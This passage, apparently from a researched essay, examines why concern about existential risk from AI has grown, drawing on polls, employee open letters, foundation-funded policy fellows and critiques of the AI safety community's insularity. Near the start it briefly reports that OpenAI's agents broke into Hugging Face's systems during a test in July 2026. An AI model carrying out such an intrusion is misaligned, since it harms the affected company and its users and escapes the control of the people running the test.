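In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Observatory's next survey, two months later, showed a rise of 9 points. But the previous survey was 20 months earlier, and *AI 2027*, the film about it, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book had all appeared in between. Any of these might have contributed, and so might the experience of using much better chatbots.

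In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The Observatory's latest survey was public by 19 August, after the attack but before the September warnings from Anthropic's staff and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The summer's incidents may have helped raise awareness, as the Observatory suggests, but the dates alone cannot establish this. Awareness was already rising, and at the pace of the previous 20 months it would have gained 3 or 4 points by August even without an attack by an agent. Claude Mythos also came out during those eight months. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) draws on a survey from the last full week of June, before the attack, which found that concern about AI had already grown over the years. The events also influence one another, since an attack leads to warnings and the warnings lead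 to news coverage, so a viewer who becomes worried may not know which of them caused the worry.

Conservatives' concern was no higher in September 2026 than in 2023, although they too heard about ChatGPT and the Hugging Face attack. If such events changed minds by themselves, concern should have risen among both conservatives and liberals. Perhaps people also rely on politicians and commentators they trust to interpret events, and the two groups have heard different interpretations.

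Another Quinnipiac result suggests the summer changed some opinions very little. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. Before the summer, the political analyst Kobe Yank-Jacobs said in a conversation published by The Argument that he worried only a crisis would make AI a leading issue for the public. The attack on Hugging Face may not have been that crisis, since few people outside the industry use the company's services. Or the attack may have made people more afraid of extinction without changing what they expect from AI in their own lives.

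Asking people what moved them is an unreliable substitute. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four Britons said recent warnings had made them use AI less or stop using it. Some of them may have been losing interest anyway and given the warnings as a more respectable reason. Records of their AI use before and after the warnings would show whether their behaviour changed, but not why.

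### Catching an event in the middle of a survey

A poll can give much stronger evidence of what changed people's views if an unexpected event happens while it is under way. Suppose a poll runs for ten days, and on the fifth day news breaks that AI agents have attacked a company. People interviewed on days four and six have lived through the same years of chatbots and films about AI. If those interviewed on day six are clearly more worried, the news is the most likely reason.

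This works only if the pollster randomly assigns the day each person is invited, because people who answer promptly may differ from those who need three reminders. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 24% to 29%, the pollster would also need about 1,200 people on each side of the event, four times as many as the Observatory interviews in one survey. The result would cover only the first few days after the event.

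Politico's poll began on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for slower AI development. There is no matching poll from the week before, so we can't use it to measure whether his call changed public opinion.

### Counting signatures

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* puts the number at over 1,200 and reports that the signatories asked for international coordination and slower development of the most advanced systems. The signatories wanted limits on their own employers' work, so their signatures are good evidence of open support for slowing down. Having so many insiders share the worry also makes it harder to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding.

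In the French part of Politico's poll, 25% of respondents thought that AI lab employees' warnings of extinction were marketing meant to make the companies' products look powerful, while 49% thought the employees sincerely believed in the danger.

The letter does not show how or when the signatories came to their view. Some may have joined a laboratory years ago because they were already afraid of AI, while others may have changed their minds after the attack on Hugging Face that same month. Others may have signed because a colleague they respect asked them to.

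The count is also hard to interpret without knowing how many employees saw the letter and declined to sign. Some may have disagreed with it, and others may have agreed but feared for their jobs. Comparing the total with those of earlier letters would not help, because scientists and public figures were sought out to sign the 2023 extinction statement, while anyone could sign the 2025 superintelligence statement. An anonymous survey asking staff at the same companies when they first became worried, and what they were reading or working on at the time, would provide far more evidence about persuasion than another thousand signatures.

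## Outside studies and criticism

Many of the people who study how others come to worry about AI are worried themselves, or work for organisations that want more people to worry. Academics and reporters without that commitment have also examined the community, mostly asking what holds it together and who funds it.

### How the community produces its knowledge

The main academic study is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy. They looked at web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that effective altruists, people concerned with the far future and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of deciding what it knows.

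Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI. She takes a job building language models and spends her evenings on safety papers she finds through the same forums. Then she realises that the people who shaped her career are also shaping what companies, universities and governments think about AI. Several of Bergal's nine could have told a similar story. Ahmed and colleagues see one community supplying the student's question, reading and job, whereas Bergal would see her finding useful work.

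*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed's study to propose rules for the field. It describes a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation, where close networks and shared jargon give a fairly small group a lot of influence over policy.

Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, including the AI ethics researchers who focus on present harms such as biased decisions. Without a comparison, it's hard to know whether AI safety is unusual, since economists also have prizes, favourite forums and senior people whose approval matters. Watching forums and competitions shows how ideas circulate, but not what changed any particular member's mind.

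Ahmed has since gone further, arguing in Computer Says Maybe's *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* that the community keeps itself going by reproducing its own urgency, much of it rooted in American fear of China. This describes Aschenbrenner's essay quite well, but it fits Hinton and Bengio poorly, since they were reacting to what AI systems could do.

### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen people who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's summary for Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), three senators who were helping Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, with AI legislation each had one of these fellows, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.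 Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. According to *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*, a post on LessWrong, the reporter Brendan Bordelon wrote a series of articles on such networks.

The arrangement is legal, since a 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in government. Many of the placements came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which received $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy to get started, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, Horizon defends its work by saying that lawmakers struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy and need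 staff who understand the next technology.

Supporters also point to results. The charity adviser Founders Pledge reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Donors will see this as success and critics will see it as proof of lasting influence, but it doesn't show whether any fellow changed a law. Researchers could check by comparing the bills backed by offices that had a fellow with those backed by similar offices that didn't.

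Lazzaro calls the influence covert. Founders Pledge links to a list of Horizon's fellows and their accomplishments, so anyone who knows where to look can find them, but a voter who calls a senator's office about AI is still unlikely to learn who pays the adviser.

### Whether a few donors bought a consensus

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German foundation that promotes liberal politics, argues that the debate about existential risk "did not arise organically" but came from a network close to effective altruism, whose billionaire backers have spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put Open Philanthropy's grants in this field at $330 million by 2023 and say the importance of these grants is hard to overstate. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), donors aimed this kind of money at elite institutions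 rather than the public for a decade.

Such funding can mislead people even if every author is sincere, because a foundation can choose people who already agree with it. An official might read in a survey, a think-tank paper and a news article that AI could end humanity, then hear the same from her adviser. If one foundation helped to pay for all four, she has heard far fewer independent opinions than she thinks.

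Critics have also criticised a survey that AI Impacts published in January 2024. Half of the 2,778 AI researchers who responded gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns, said a growing number of people were reconsidering whether it should set the agenda for AI. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, declined to take part because he thought many questions took the "AI-doomer" point of view. Some questions asked respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything.

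Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people supposed. Both points may be true, but neither shows that the sample was representative. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, so the half of respondents who gave 5% or more make up about 7% of those invited. Nobody knows what the roughly 17,000 who didn't respond think. Dietterich's refusal suggests that some sceptics stayed away, but Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she doesn't answer such emails from strangers.

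The worry also predates the donors. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of the "dominance of the machine". Hinton and Bengio became alarmed without going through a fellowship. If the donors wanted to manufacture agreement, they have had little success. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, but his reviewers' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than a million.

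The other side was spending money in Washington too. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022. Open Philanthropy's $330 million, spread over the years since 2016, comes to a little over $40 million a year. The comparison is crude, since the companies also lobbied about matters other than AI and most of the grants did not pay for lobbying. It is also out of date, since Coefficient Giving now commits far more each year.

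Money from industry may affect academic research too. Burrell and Metcalf's *Introduction for the special issue* (First Monday, 2024) argues that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. If they are right, critics who say donors have distorted opinion can't treat ordinary AI research as a neutral baseline.

The charge against donors seems partly right. They probably made concern about existential risk from AI much more visible in government and universities, and they helped to pay for some of the evidence that people cite for its popularity. But they did not invent the concern, and their money doesn't explain why some of the scientists least in need of funding came to share it.

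### Pizza, friends and pressure

Recruiters look for young people. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes students discussing their careers at the first meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania. Half of the respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had encountered the movement's ideas by age 20. Students that age have little experience against which to test a confident argument, and they may be choosing their friends and professions at the same time.

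Belonging can be a large part of the attraction. *The Seeker's Game*, a set of portraits based on interviews in the San Francisco Bay Area, includes Romeo, a graduate who comes to Berkeley for an AI safety programme. After years among people he found tribal or absorbed in trivia, his first week feels like coming home. Someone who feels that way has a lot to lose by deciding that the argument for AI risk is wrong.

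In a few groups on the edge of the rationalist community, the pressure became much worse. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* draws on interviews with ten people connected with such groups, including the Zizians, whom American authorities have linked to several killings. The writer is a rationalist whose interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. Those ties made people candid, but they also made it harder for the writer to be neutral in concluding that the wider community is "remarkably functional".

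The best reply to this criticism is that young people join almost anything through recruitment or friends. Banks and consultancies recruit the same students, and friends introduce people to churches, rowing clubs and political parties. A belief someone picks up from a friend can also be correct. Habryka's refusal to recruit schoolchildren suggests that at least some funders see the danger in recruiting young people.

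Hinton was 75 when he left Google, and he had not come to his view through friends in a student group. His case shows that people can come to see AI as an existential risk without social pressure, but it doesn't show how much pressure a 19-year-old feels. Studying how people leave the community would give better evidence. Someone whose employer, housemates and closest friends all belong to it could lose all three by changing their mind about AI, even if nobody is unkind to them. Researchers could trace people who have left and ask whether they kept their friends.

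### A closed circle

Some of the sharpest complaints about the AI safety field's insularity come from people within it. Campos, who founded an AI safety organisation, and Schiff write that only a minority of people at two early centres, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, had a background in technical AI research. Much of the field's work appeared on forums without formal peer review, and critics have called the result a "near-monoculture". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that safety researchers escaped academia's bad habits by building a separate intellectual world, but perhaps gave up some of academia's strengths. One reader who runs a safety programme replied in Transformer that the field does put too much weight on fast progress.

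The community's standards can also be hard on people who think differently. Another person in *The Seeker's Game*, Adrian, develops his ideas freely, then rewrites them with citations and explicit arguments before posting them on LessWrong, because he expects readers to dismiss them otherwise. Most journal editors would also ask him for citations and explicit arguments, though a critic might call this conformity.

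Defenders can say they had to build a field because there was no established one when they started. They also haven't stayed loyal to its founders' opinions. Campos and Schiff describe how, from about 2015, influence moved from Yudkowsky's circle to people such as Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who were less pessimistic about making AI safe and expected more gradual progress. The two camps still disagree about whether companies like Anthropic do more good than harm.

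*From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of the community's posts, found that the community's attention shifted towards more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT. Most people who posted wrote about the whole range of risks, so the community did not split into camps. This counts against the idea that members only repeat their authorities, though they were responding to a new technology, which is easier than responding to a critic.

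Counts of publications give a mixed answer. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, collected 3,437 documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk and sorted the relevant ones into groups with similar reference lists. About 60% of publications came from the United States and Britain, around 75% of authors were men, and none of the ten most prolific authors was a woman. A small circle wrote most of the papers on the field's foundations and on feeding people after a catastrophe. The papers on AI had no such concentration. (Jehn and colleagues work on these risks themselves, and their method misses most blog posts, where a closed circle might be easier to find.)

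Links between AI safety researchers and outsiders look weaker. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps the chains of authors that connect people in AI safety with people in AI ethics. The 1% of authors with the most connections appear on 58% of the shortest chains between the two groups, significantly more than expected by chance. When the researchers removed 100 of the best-connected authors from the map, the remaining links disappeared much faster than in the random networks they used for comparison. The two fields might lose most of their contact if a few dozen well-connected people changed jobs.

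However, this gap doesn't show which group is avoiding the other. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought the two groups wanted similar things but had trouble finding the right people on the other side. One said of a conference meant for both that "the safety groups have money and presence". Labels may also widen the gap. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews AI safety research and finds that much of it concerns making ordinary systems reliable, so outsiders who avoid "AI safety" because they think it is all about extinction may be avoiding research on their own subject.

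This complaint has the most support of the four discussed here, partly because so many insiders agree with it. As a remedy, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* suggests requiring researchers to share their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems. Outsiders could then check a claim without knowing or trusting the person who made it.

### Whether alarm helps the companies

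A company that warns its product could end the world also implies that the product is extremely powerful. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares AI executives to tobacco executives. It describes how Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a 2023 speech, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and a few months later pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act. AlgorithmWatch doubts that there was a secret plan and thinks the executives more likely saw that the story was effective and kept telling it.

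Worry about AI has also helped AI companies more directly. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became their first investor. Open Philanthropy later granted OpenAI $30 million, which the company could spend on building AI faster. Defenders of the grant say that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the funder gained some say over safety, which may be true. Insiders also worry about speeding up AI. Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, closed one of its main programmes partly because it might have done so.

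The charge is much weaker as an account of what companies want today. The journalist Jasmine Sun, in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley and says that investors such as Marc Andreessen have tied AI safety to "woke" politics. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophes. The governor vetoed it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for limits on their own employers, which is hard to explain as advertising.

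The critics also disagree about how alarm has affected regulation. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation presents SB 1047 as the best example of alarmists' influence on politics, while AlgorithmWatch thinks alarm has helped companies escape regulation. Each could be right about a different law, but if alarm produced SB 1047, which the companies fought, it hasn't reliably helped them.

AlgorithmWatch's charge depends partly on the claim that warnings about extinction distract people from other harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this among ordinary readers, though they did not test commissioners or senators. A company could also believe its own warning and still use it to argue for the rules that suit it best. Motives are therefore a poor guide, and each company's requests to lawmakers are a better one.

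### When a belief's origins matter

Even if all four complaints were correct, they would not show that AI is safe. A child who believes that the Earth goes round the Sun only because her teacher would otherwise be cross has a bad reason for a true belief. Concluding that a belief is false because people came to it in a bad way is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

Émile Torres, a philosopher, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, come close to this at times. *Rationalist community* describes how they link rationalism with several other philosophies, and Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports Torres's view that these ideas belong together, including the hope that humans will merge with machines. Much of this is historically accurate. Jehn and colleagues also found direct connections between early researchers on existential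 risk and transhumanism, the movement that looks forward to a "post-human" future. But Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to bring about advanced AI sooner, and it turned to the danger only around 2005. A desire to be saved by machines would explain the institute's original aim much better than its later fear of AI.

An essay published by the SSRC, an American social science council, compares stories of AI doom to religious prophecy, since both describe a corrupt world, a warning, a time of trials and a final crisis. The likeness is real, but a geologist's warning about a volcano can have most of the same parts.

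Origins do give a reason for doubt when the process would have produced the belief just as easily if it were false. The official with her four sources shows how this works. In the language of odds:

Odds after hearing a source = odds before × (chance of hearing this if the claim is true ÷ chance of hearing it if the claim is false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts by giving the claim a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, and that each source is twice as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real as if it isn't. Four independent sources double the odds four times, to 16 to 19, or about 46%. If she then learns that all four were repeating one report, she should count it once, which gives 2 to 19, or about 10%. If the author of that report would have raised the alarm whatever the facts were, she should go back to 5%.

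Learning about the funding can therefore remove most of her reason for belief, but it gives her no reason to believe less than she did at the start. For that, she needs evidence about AI itself. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) assesses some arguments of that kind, including one that people would have several chances to intervene before a catastrophe. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on the funding.

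How much someone should doubt the belief depends on their reasons for holding it. A student who worries mainly because everyone in her group does should discount their agreement heavily, since they read the same books and joined for similar reasons. If she has worked through the six steps of Carlsmith's argument herself, the group matters less, though it may have influenced which objections she has heard.

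The same test applies to people who are not worried. An engineer with shares in an AI company would probably have found reasons to stay calm whether or not the danger was real, so his calm is weak evidence too.
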